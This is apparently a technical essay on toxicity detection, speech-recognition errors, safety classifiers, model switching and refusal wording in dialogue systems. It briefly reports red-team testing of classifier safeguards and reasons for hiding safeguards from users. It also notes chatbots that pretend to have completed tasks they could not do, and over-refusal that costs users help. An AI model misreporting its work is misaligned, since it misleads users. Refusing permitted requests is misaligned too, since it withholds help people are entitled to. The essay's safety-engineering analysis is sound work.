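BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* describes a garage's voicemail inviting a customer to an event between "the sixth and tenth of March". Apple's transcription included a question about whether she had "been able to have sex" and, later, an insult. The recogniser may have transcribed "sixth" as "sex", but nothing in the call explains the insult. Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology, thought the phone line, background noise and the caller's scripted delivery all contributed. If a voice assistant had received this transcript, a text detector would have correctly flagged it as toxic, and the assistant would have rebuked a polite caller.

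Researchers have reported such errors before. For *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022), they searched automatic transcripts of children's YouTube videos for 16 highly inappropriate words. For nearly one video in ten, the transcript from Google or Amazon contained at least one of these words.

Recognisers can also write whole sentences when nobody is speaking. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection on a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence.

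If those rates held for a voice assistant, about 0.38% of transcripts would contain harmful invented text. If all of that text looked toxic and 0.9% of messages were unsafe, a flawless text detector would raise about 377 false alarms for every 900 real cases. This is an overestimate, because some of the invented text merely claimed a false authority. Improving the detector could not remove these false alarms, because the text it reads really is toxic.

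The problem persists in newer versions. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech. The model produced words for 62% of near-silent clips, 97% of music clips and 90% of other sounds. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that some invented phrases recur often enough that a list of them can serve as a filter. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) gives their measured rate as 40.3%, which is lower than Zolkepli's, probably because the sounds and clip lengths differed.

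The recogniser invents text much less often when it receives only speech. Zolkepli found clear failures in 0.41% of podcast and YouTube clips cut to the spoken parts, but in 55% of uncut YouTube clips. Detecting speech before transcription should therefore prevent many false accusations, especially on a device like the smartwatch, whose microphone picks up other people and broadcasts.

Training the recogniser to stay silent can also make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper with such training wrote words for only 9% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. It also dropped the speech entirely in 58% of clips with repeated words, so it might miss someone saying "stop, stop, stop". Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings in which a speaker says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. In the best version, inventions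 on near-silent clips fell to 2.4% and recovery of spoken phrases rose to 83%.

Some recognisers hide profanity on purpose. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) describes a recogniser that masks hateful words as it transcribes, and reports that the recogniser also masks some harmless words and misses some hateful ones. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of eleven systems, found that systems with clean-up settings wrote the message the speaker meant instead of every word. It also found that some systems omitted many whispered words that others transcribed.

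With such settings, "set a bloody alarm, you idiot" might reach the assistant as "set an alarm". This may do no harm, since the assistant can still set the alarm, but the same settings could remove a threat. The detector should therefore receive the least edited transcript available, even if the user's screen shows a masked one. It should also receive the recogniser's confidence scores, so that the system doesn't accuse anyone over a single doubtful word.

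### Detecting toxicity from the audio

A detector that analyses the sound avoids many of these errors and can also use tone of voice. In *ToxicTone*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Mandarin recordings from the web. They first ran a text classifier over machine transcripts of 770,000 clips and kept about 52,000 that it scored as very likely toxic. Annotators who listened to these clips judged only 32% of them toxic.

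On this collection, a detector that used transcripts had an F1 of 57.5%. One that used audio with an encoder from the same family scored 54.0%, and the best audio-only detector, which combined three audio encoders, scored 61.9%. Combining the transcript, the audio and an emotion model raised the score to 64.2%. The test may understate the value of sound, because the selection left out most clips in which polite words were spoken in a menacing tone. In preliminary experiments on Urdu, *MUTEX* (2026) found a smaller benefit from sound. Adding an audio classifier to the transcript improved F1 by 2.3%.

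Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied tone in *Beyond Content*. In 6,728 of their 32,561 English clips, the words are harmless and only the delivery is toxic. Their detector, ToxiAlert, identified toxic tone with an F1 of 83%, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3% for GPT-4o Audio. However, ToxiAlert had the advantage of training on the same collection, which includes many synthetic voices. The definition of toxicity is also very broad. It covers sarcasm and frightening voices, so it could include a user who says "oh, brilliant" when an assistant fails for the third time, even though that user hardly needs a warning.

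General audio models detect toxicity better when the words themselves can be toxic. In *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation of such models, GPT-4o mini Audio detected toxicity with an average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 58.7% for the smaller Qwen2-Audio.

False alarms remain the main obstacle. Ba and colleagues also tested the detectors, without further training, on DeToxy-B, another collection of English speech. ToxiAlert caught 81% of the toxic clips and GPT-4o Audio caught 49%. The published averages imply that ToxiAlert also flagged about 36% of the safe clips and GPT-4o Audio about 10%. If 0.9% of messages were toxic, only about 2% of ToxiAlert's alarms and 4% of GPT-4o Audio's would be correct. Neither detector's alarm should trigger a rebuke by itself, but a second check could still use the audio to help determine whether a suspicious transcript is accurate.

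## Deciding where the checks sit and what takes over when one fires

A detector only produces a label or a score. Designers still have to decide which text it checks, what the user receives when it flags something, and what happens when the detector stops working.

### Checking the message, the reply or both

A check on the user's message can stop the system before the language model starts. This saves the cost of generating a reply and prevents any action the message might trigger, such as cancelling an order. OpenAI's guide to guardrails describes a blocking mode and a parallel mode for such checks. In blocking mode, the model starts only after the check passes, so the user waits longer. In parallel mode, both start together, which reduces the wait, but the model may already have used a tool when the check flags the message. Parallel mode is reasonable for a chatbot that only talks, but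 an assistant that moves money should use blocking mode.

Several checks can also run side by side, so the user waits only for the slowest one. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that this can go wrong when a check alters the text. If one check masks a phone number while another is reading the message, the result may depend on which finishes first.

The main weakness of an input check is that it runs before there is a reply to judge. On the help forum Microsoft Learn, a developer describes an assistant built to answer worries about vaccines calmly and factually. "Are vaccines safe?" went through, but Microsoft's filter rejected "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" before the model could respond, so users who had heard the false claim got an error instead of a correction.

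A check on the draft reply would probably have passed that correction. It can also catch harmful replies to innocent messages. Holding the reply back for the check causes a delay, which some services shorten by checking the reply as the model writes it. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation from October 2024, describes a filter that releases a reply in segments and stops when it detects harmful content. An app can delete half a sentence from the screen, but a voice agent can't take back words it has spoken, so it should check each sentence before sending it to speech synthesis.

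An output check that reads only the reply, as Emora's did, will miss a harmless-looking "For sure" after a racist remark. A better check reads the reply together with the user's message. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted this design for its safeguards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of these safeguards. Testers tried to get past each one, and a method counted as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

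| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million test prompts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on message and reply | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, behind a cheaper check | 28 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

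The design that reads both sides had less than half the older design's rate of serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more. The lower rate could be luck, because testers found two weaknesses in the new design and would have expected only about four at the older design's rate.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third compared with the older design in the table, and the two designs in between refused even fewer queries than the new one. The 0.05% figure includes every refused query, even any that did ask about weapons, so the false alarm rate was at most about 0.05%.

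In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, a toxicity detector with that false-alarm rate and 90% recall would flag 810 toxic messages and about 50 safe ones. It probably couldn't match that rate, because insults and prejudice are harder to separate from ordinary conversation than questions about making weapons are.

### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

The last two designs in the table save money by screening in two stages. A cheap check runs on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers the second check, so designers can make the first stage very sensitive.

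In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the language model already computes as it writes. Over a month of traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. If the system had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have issued about 110 times as many refusals.

However, the second stage never checks anything the first stage clears. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor, makes this point in a passage on how large AI companies screen traffic. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measures the loss in a different field, detecting attacks on websites. On its own, the strong model caught 99% of one unfamiliar kind of attack. When a first stage forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to it, the pair caught 19% or 79%, depending on which first stage was used.

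The word list in the HateCheck comparison missed 60.7% of implicit hate. A two-stage system with that list as its first stage would miss at least as much, no matter how good its second stage was. This is a strong argument against using a word list as the first stage in a dialogue system.

Two-stage screening can be quick. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a multi-stage toxicity check sent messages to its last stage if their scores were close to a threshold of 0.15. With a margin of 0.05, only scores between 0.10 and 0.20 went to that stage, and the check took 59 milliseconds. With a margin of 0.15, everything below 0.30 did, which was most of the messages, and the check took 75 milliseconds. That would add only about a tenth to the 755 milliseconds that the hospital receptionist took to make its first sound.

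A check that uses a reasoning model can take much longer. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs such a check separately from the conversation so that it doesn't delay the reply. It may then finish too late to stop the reply, but it could still affect what happens next.

### Training the model to give a safe answer

A filter can pass or block a reply, but training can change what the model writes. OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the user's message whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this could be unreliable. The model o3 gave full technical details for igniting fireworks when the question sounded neutral, but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more suspicious.

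For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe-completions, which judges the answer instead of the question. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. During training, two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the model receives

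reward = helpfulness × safety

For example, a dangerous reply that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety earns nothing, and a bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1. A safe general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, so training favours it over both.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, some of which were harmless prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30% of the time.

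Its mistakes also tended to be milder. Among unsafe replies to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of the gap. In the controlled comparison, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

Safe-completion training suits biased questions because explaining where a stereotype comes from is safer and more useful than refusing to answer. It also doesn't make the user wait for a separate check. But training can't guarantee that any particular reply will be safe, and engineers can't correct it overnight by adjusting a threshold. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* therefore presents it as one layer of GPT-5's protection, alongside input analysis and content filtering.

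### Chirpy Cardinal's two fallback layers

When a check rejects the reply, or the system has none, something has to take its place. The safest replacement is a fixed sentence, because people can read it in advance, but it can't respond to what the user said. A language model can, but it may introduce new mistakes. Chirpy Cardinal, the Stanford socialbot, used both. Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, describe a design that works roughly as follows:

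1. At the start of each turn, the system asks a small language model for possible replies, before it knows whether it will need one.
2. A filter removes offensive, empty and repetitive replies.
3. All the topic handlers try to compose a reply at the same time. If the handler in charge crashes, another takes over.
4. If no handler has a suitable reply, the neural fallback chooses one of the language model's replies, with all questions removed.
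5. If that fails too, the system gives a prewritten reply such as "Sorry, I don't know how to answer that".

The early start matters because the language model took nearly a second on average and two seconds at worst. Both fallback components also run on every turn, so the system doesn't have to start them after it finds a problem.

Chi and colleagues limited the language model's questions because they often had nothing to do with the current topic and disoriented users. A new question could also lead the conversation to another subject that no topic handler covered.

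This order works well when the user has raised an unfamiliar subject, but it is risky after toxic input. The small language model was a compressed version of Blender, the chatbot family that agreed with offensive comments despite being trained to be polite. Removing questions still leaves a sentence like "That's so true." After an insult or a biased statement, the system should skip the neural fallback and use a reply written for that situation.

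Chirpy's safety module also blocked certain words and categories. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed blocklist can marginalise communities, so a filter that guards the fallback can repeat the main check's false alarms.

### Handing the conversation to another model or a person

Large companies can use a second full model as the fallback. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

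According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, users whose message triggers the weapons filter can continue with the older Claude Sonnet 4, rephrase the message, or report a mistake.

The two companies were guarding against different harms. A careless answer may hurt a person in distress, so a more careful model helps. A less capable model is safer for questions about pathogens, because an answer that is too good is dangerous. Toxic input is more like the first case, because a weaker model would be more likely to copy an insult or accept a prejudice. A company that switches models after a toxic message should therefore choose a more careful one.

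In June 2026, Anthropic made its switch automatic when it launched Claude Fable 5. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the flagged requests were harmless. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because one session can contain many messages and these classifiers covered far more topics.

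Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. In August, a more precise classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the earlier fallbacks were therefore unnecessary by the company's later standard.

The switch also lowered the quality of the answers users received. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable answered itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss. The combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Still, Opus's answers were far more useful than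 refusals would have been.

In the later design, the response to a flagged request depends on its topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands certain biology requests to Opus 5 and certain cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but blocks outright any attempt to extract its private reasoning. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. The fallback model has its own checks, and if these block the request too, the user has to edit it and try again.

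Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a user who switches back to the original model may trigger the same safeguard again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Anthropic tells developers who build on its models to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the history, or the refusals will continue. The checks also cover files, search results and saved memories, so the system shouldn't treat the user as the author of the flagged text by default.

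A person can take over when a mistake would be serious enough to justify the wait. OpenAI's guide shows how to pause an agent before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, until someone approves it. OpenAI also planned to alert a parent, as well as change the model, when a teenager was in acute distress. Few services could afford to have a person review every insult, but a threat or a sign of danger to life justifies human review.

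### Why users object to silent switching

GPT-4o users complained in September 2025 when they found that OpenAI was routing their emotional conversations to a different model (DigitPatrox, *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that each switch was temporary and applied to a single message. He also said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users would not think to ask unless they already suspected a switch.

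A similar complaint followed in February 2026, when a programmer wrote in Hacker News' *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that OpenAI's coding model had become slower and felt different. The programmer's logs showed that the older GPT-5.2 had been answering. OpenAI did intend to move high-risk cybersecurity requests to that model, as ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026) describes, but a commenter there on Hacker News attributed many of these cases to a bug that wrongly flagged users. Because users were not told about the switch, a false alarm looked like a fault in the model.

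Anthropic also hid one of Fable's safeguards at first, then apologised and made it visible. The argument for hiding it was that people can more easily work around a safeguard they can see, according to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic expected to accept more false alarms for a time to keep the visible version robust.

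That trade-off matters when the safeguard protects dangerous knowledge, but much less for abusive messages, because a user gains little by learning that an assistant has stopped responding normally to insults. Silent switching also makes errors harder to trace, since an engineer who doesn't know which model wrote a reply may try to fix the wrong one. A dialogue system should therefore record every switch and tell the user when the change could affect the answer.

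### When the check itself fails

A safety classifier can crash or take too long, and the system then has to either send the reply unchecked or block it. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, its system lets the request through unfiltered if the filter is down or doesn't finish in time. The response still carries the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field, so an application that checks only the code would not detect that the filter had failed.

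In the vaccine assistant, by contrast, the filter was running, but it returned an error that unexpectedly triggered the application's own fallback. Designers need separate signals for a check that found something and a check that didn't run, because only the first is evidence about the message.

The earlier cost rule helps with the choice. Suppose 0.9% of messages are toxic, 5% of the ordinary replies to them would be harmful, and 0.1% of the ordinary replies to other messages would be. The overall chance of a harmful reply is then

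0.009 × 0.05 + 0.991 × 0.001 = 0.00144

If a harmful reply is 50 times as bad as a dull one, sending an unchecked reply is on average as bad as 0.07 dull replies, while blocking it produces one dull reply. The system should let the message through unless a harmful reply is about 700 times as bad as a dull one. That could be true for a children's toy or an agent that can transfer money.

This calculation assumes that the check fails on messages at random. If it mostly times out on long or unusual messages, the unchecked ones may be riskier than average. A long outage also makes blocking worse for users, because someone who receives the same fallback reply ten times in a row has effectively lost the service.

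During an outage, an assistant has options between letting everything through and blocking everything. It could keep answering simple questions but stop using tools, or give only prewritten replies on sensitive subjects. The smartwatch for older people should still place an emergency call when its toxicity filter is down.

### Layers that fail together

The last fallback should depend on as few components as possible, because the system needs it when other components have failed. Chirpy's neural fallback used the same language model as several of its topic handlers. If that model stopped responding, the neural fallback would fail just as those handlers lost part of their function, but the prewritten sentence would still be available.

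Even a fixed sentence can fail if too much has to happen before the system reaches it. Chirpy began each turn by fetching the conversation's state from an external database, then ran language analysis on remote computers. A robust last resort does not depend on either step, so the program that speaks to the user can keep its own copy of the sentence and use it whenever no reply arrives within a set time. A voice system can also store a recording of the sentence in case speech synthesis fails.

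Shared weaknesses reduce the value of extra checks too. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of toxic messages, and either one can block a message. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses when the first has missed)

If their errors are independent, this is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If both miss exactly the same messages, it is 10%, and the second check adds nothing. The true figure usually lies in between. (It can be below 1% if one check is especially good at what the other misses.)

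If two checks each miss 10% of toxic messages, errors in a transcript they share can push the proportion missed by both towards 10%. Suppose the speech recogniser removes the offensive words from 5% of toxic messages, so that both checks miss all of these. To miss 10% overall, each must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining messages. If those other misses are independent, both checks miss about 5.3% of all toxic messages, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent. A third check on the same transcript would barely help, because the 5% with missing words would still get through.

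Checks that examine different evidence are less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their internal probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. But in a voice system, a check on the original audio could recover a word missing from the transcript, while the probe couldn't, because it reads the internal state of a model that received the same transcript.

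Adding checks also changes the false alarm rate. If two independent checks each flag 0.5% of safe messages and either can block, together they block about 1%. If the system blocks only when both flag a message, false alarms almost disappear, but with the miss rates above, 19% of toxic messages get through. Because most alarms from the audio detectors described earlier would be false, such a detector could trigger a second transcription instead of blocking the message, which might recover the missing words for the text check.

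## Wording a fallback for a question the system cannot answer

A fixed fallback sentence is reliable, but it can seem to ignore what the user said. In an example from Shrivastava and colleagues, a user asks a flight-booking assistant "Can I talk to PM Modi?" and it replies "I'm not sure about that", which would fit almost any question. They write that such replies make the query seem unacknowledged or misunderstood. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) write in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* that stock sentences in an earlier version of the socialbot Chirpy Cardinal made users feel "ignored and not understood".

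These are designers' judgements, and the evidence for them is thin. Shrivastava and colleagues base the claim that fixed replies lower engagement on *A Wizard-of-Oz Study on A Non-Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Yu, Nicolich-Henkin and colleagues, 2016), which tested a chatbot called TickTock on 22 students. When TickTock had no good reply, it made a prewritten move, such as changing the subject, telling a joke or proposing an activity. With 12 of the students, it also made such a move whenever an expert following the conversation judged that the student was losing interest. Outside observers found this second version more engaging in 12 of 25 comparisons and the first in 3.

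Both versions used prewritten replies, so the experiment never compared a fixed reply with one adapted to the question. There is weak evidence that adapting the reply may help. When a student's interest was low, the move that quoted the user's own words, as in "Previously, you said 'I like music'", raised it in 3 of 4 cases, compared with 12 of 22 for the other moves. (The paper gives an overall success rate of 72%, but its counts add up to 15 of 26, or 58%.) Four cases are too few to draw a conclusion, and interest that has just fallen often recovers anyway.

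### Turning a question into a reply

Shrivastava and colleagues built two programs that work the user's question into the fallback. The first uses grammar rules. Given "Who is the Duke of Scotland?", it works as follows:

1. A parser identifies how the words depend on each other grammatically.
2. The program looks for a matching template. The original paper describes nine, and the published version lists eleven.
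3. The template puts the words into the order of a statement: "who the Duke of Scotland is".
4. The program swaps pronouns, so that "you" becomes "I" and "your" becomes "my".
5. It sometimes replaces a name with a general phrase such as "that place".
6. It adds a randomly chosen opening and ending.

The result is "I can't be sure who the Duke of Scotland is." If no template matches, the program picks a fixed sentence.

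The second program is a text generator trained on the output of the first. Its training data came from Quora Question Pairs, a collection of questions from a public website, with labels showing which ones mean the same. The researchers ran the rules on one question of a pair and attached the reply to the other question, so that the generator wouldn't simply memorise the templates. For example, if the rules produced "I'm not sure how you can learn to swim", the generator might see that reply next to "What is the best way to learn swimming?" The researchers used 80% of the resulting 100,000 question-reply pairs to train T5, a language model from Google.

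| Measure | Grammar rules | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered | 54.6% | 100% |
| Grammatical replies | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| Relevance to the question (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.66 |
| New words per reply | 0.91 | 2.57 |

Engineering graduates judged the grammar and relevance. Full coverage means only that the generator always produces something. A fixed sentence would also have full coverage and perfect grammar, so of these measures, either program could beat it only on relevance. The study reports no ratings of fixed sentences and didn't measure whether people wanted to keep talking. It therefore shows that a program can produce contextual fallbacks, but not that users prefer them.

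### Content the user never mentioned

The generator's replies are less relevant partly because they add content that isn't in the question. Asked how to join MIT, it replied that it wasn't sure what the eligibility criteria were. Asked how to drive more traffic to a website, it mentioned "free traffic". Asked about the effect of withdrawing India's 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, it said it wasn't sure what its views on Prime Minister Modi's decision were. This reply brings a politician into a question about banknotes and implies that the program has political opinions.

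Shrivastava and colleagues mostly see such additions as a benefit of T5's existing knowledge, though they concede that the rules would be safer if "MIT" meant something other than the university. The training method probably contributed too. Every example paired a question with the reply to a slightly different question, so the generator learned to change the question slightly.

One of the best reasons to repeat the user's words in a fallback is that repetition exposes transcription errors. If a smart-home assistant replied "I'm not sure how to turn your feet down", the user would know at once that it had misheard "heat". A generator that rewrites questions weakens this benefit, because the user can't tell a misheard word from a loose paraphrase.

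A team could instead teach its main reply generator to produce fallbacks, but *On Controlling Fallback Responses for Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2022) found that simple ways of doing so made the generator less informative on questions it could answer. In the paper's solution, the generator first outputs a marker that steers the reply towards either an informative answer or a fallback.

### A biased question in the template

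Shrivastava and colleagues also recommend fallbacks for toxic queries, but their reported evaluation doesn't measure how the method handles them. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand, and putting "Why are [group] so lazy?" into statement order gives "I'm not sure why [group] are so lazy."

With this reply, the system says it doesn't know why the group is lazy, which implies that the group is lazy. A clause that begins with "why", "who" or "when" usually implies that what it describes is true, even after "I'm not sure". For example, "I'm not sure who broke the window" implies that somebody broke it. The system therefore agrees with the prejudice while appearing to decline the question.

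None of the published templates covers "why", so the rule-based program would probably answer that exact question with a fixed sentence. But similar questions fit the templates, and the generator replies to everything, so it could well produce the sentence above. The first four replies below come from applying the rules by hand, and the last row adapts an example from the published paper.

| Question | Reply | Problem |
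|---|---|---|
| What is the reason [group] are so lazy? | I'm not sure what the reason [group] are so lazy is. | Accepts the prejudice |
| Are [group] lazy? | I'm not sure if [group] are lazy. | Treats the prejudice as an open question |
| Are you stupid? | I'm not sure if I am stupid. | Turns the insult into a remark about itself |
| What is your fucking problem? | I'm not sure what my fucking problem is. | Repeats the swear word |
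| When will you submit your thesis? | I don't know when I will submit my thesis. | Implies that the program is writing a thesis |

A profanity check on the reply would catch only the fourth. Human raters who judged only grammar and relevance might also miss the first, because it is clumsy but very close to the question.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a stricter standard. Under its scoring instructions, a reply gets credit only if it clearly challenges or rejects the stereotype in a question. A fixed reply such as "I'm not sure about that" would fail because it ignores the stereotype, but it is still less harmful than a reply that restates the prejudice in the system's own voice.

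### When a reply may repeat the user's words

These examples suggest a rule: a reply may repeat the user's words only if the system could truthfully state everything that those words take for granted. A designer can apply it in three steps:

1. Remove "I'm not sure" from the draft and list what the remaining clause assumes. "Where you can buy a tent" assumes only that shops sell tents. "Who the Duke of Scotland is" assumes that there is such a duke, although no such title exists.
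2. If the user asked a yes-or-no question, consider whether a well-informed person would leave it open. "I'm not sure if the museum opens on Mondays" passes, and "I'm not sure if [group] are lazy" doesn't.
3. Check that the words are neither abusive nor doubtful. If the transcript is doubtful, the system can repeat the words as a question, as in "Did you say 'feet down'?"

A fallback can repeat the insult without breaking the rule, as long as it doesn't imply that the insult is true. For example, "I'm not sure where the stereotype that [group] are lazy comes from" implies only that the stereotype exists.

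To apply the rule automatically, a system must detect false assumptions, and the fact-checking methods described earlier rejected too many true ones. A false alarm there meant wrongly correcting the user, but in a fallback it only replaces a personalised sentence with a plain one. Designers can therefore use a strict check, and should leave out the repetition whenever the result is unclear.

Naming only the topic is often a good compromise. "I can't help with visas" shows that the system recognized the topic, without repeating any claim in the question. This doesn't work for questions about people, because "I can't help with questions about [group]" could itself insult a member of that group.

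Repetition also takes time. The rule-based replies averaged 11.8 words, which take nearly five seconds to say at 150 words a minute. "I'm not sure about that" takes two seconds at the same speed. A voice assistant that has something useful to offer should usually use the time for that instead.

### How language models say they can't answer

A current language model can adapt a refusal to the question without templates. The harder problem is getting it to admit that it can't do something. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined conversations in which users asked a chatbot for something beyond its abilities. The chatbots responded in five ways:

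- refusing
- answering with qualifications
- steering the user to a different task
- pretending to have done what the user asked
- attempting the task without mentioning any limitation

The last two can leave the user unaware that anything is wrong, so they are worse than even the dullest fixed sentence, which at least lets the user know to look elsewhere.

An honest statement of limits can still be unhelpful. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question, "why are you qualified", for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT took "you" to mean itself, the same mistake the pronoun-swapping rule produces with the thesis, and replied that it had no personal qualifications or experiences. The student then asked how to answer the question and received an outline, followed by a sample response. ChatGPT could have offered that help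 the first time. The study argues that a well-formed refusal can reduce engagement as much as a wrong answer.

To make fixed replies less monotonous, some developers choose one at random from a list. A random choice can give the user a false reason, or suggest that the system is about to search for an answer when it isn't. For example, a list in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on making language models forget selected information, includes one reply that gives the training data as the reason, another that says the question is outside the system's expertise, and a third that says "That's something I need to look up." The paper proposes polite refusals that take account of the question instead.

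"I'm not sure" is also a false reason when the system has decided not to answer. Leading models seldom use it that way. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the model's rules and only 1% claimed inability. None of the models hedged its refusals. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% of those from early 2026 models.

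Giving an ethical reason for refusing is more honest than feigning ignorance, but it can sound like a judgement of the person. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals explicitly called it wrong. Li and colleagues didn't test how users reacted. When a question is biased, a reply can reduce this risk by correcting the claim instead of criticising the user for asking.

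### What users think of refusals

Two experiments tested reactions to the wording directly. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people imagine a motive for a request, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting jokes to offend people with, and then rate the reply. The five kinds of reply were a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a partial answer with only general information, and a full answer.

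People liked full answers best, even when they imagined a malicious motive. Among the alternatives, they liked partial answers best and flat refusals least. On positive measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction, partial answers lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals that gave a reason and replies that offered related information fell in between.

This favours giving people whatever the system can provide, but it isn't a reason to copy the partial answers exactly. Zheng and colleagues defined them as deliberately vague or incomplete replies that appear cooperative and never openly refuse. If a user asks about medicine doses and the system knows only half the answer, hiding the gap could be dangerous. A better reply would give the known part and say what is missing. The experiment didn't test such a reply, and users might like it less because it admits a limit.

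Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied the effects of repeated refusals. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, with a prepared mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Each person saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals either just said the system was unable to answer, or added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

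| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. Repetition might also explain the result, because people who got four refusals saw each reason twice, in the same stock wording, while people who got two saw each reason once. If a repeated reason sounds like an excuse, a more specific one might keep helping for longer. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the wording and the number of refusals separately.

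Answering more questions raises satisfaction more than improving the wording of refusals. Adding a reason to both refusals raises average satisfaction over the 18 replies by about 2 × 0.68 ÷ 18, or 0.08 points. Replies in the group without refusals averaged 3.38, so replacing one unexplained refusal with a typical answer would add about (3.38 − 1.23) ÷ 18, or 0.12 points.

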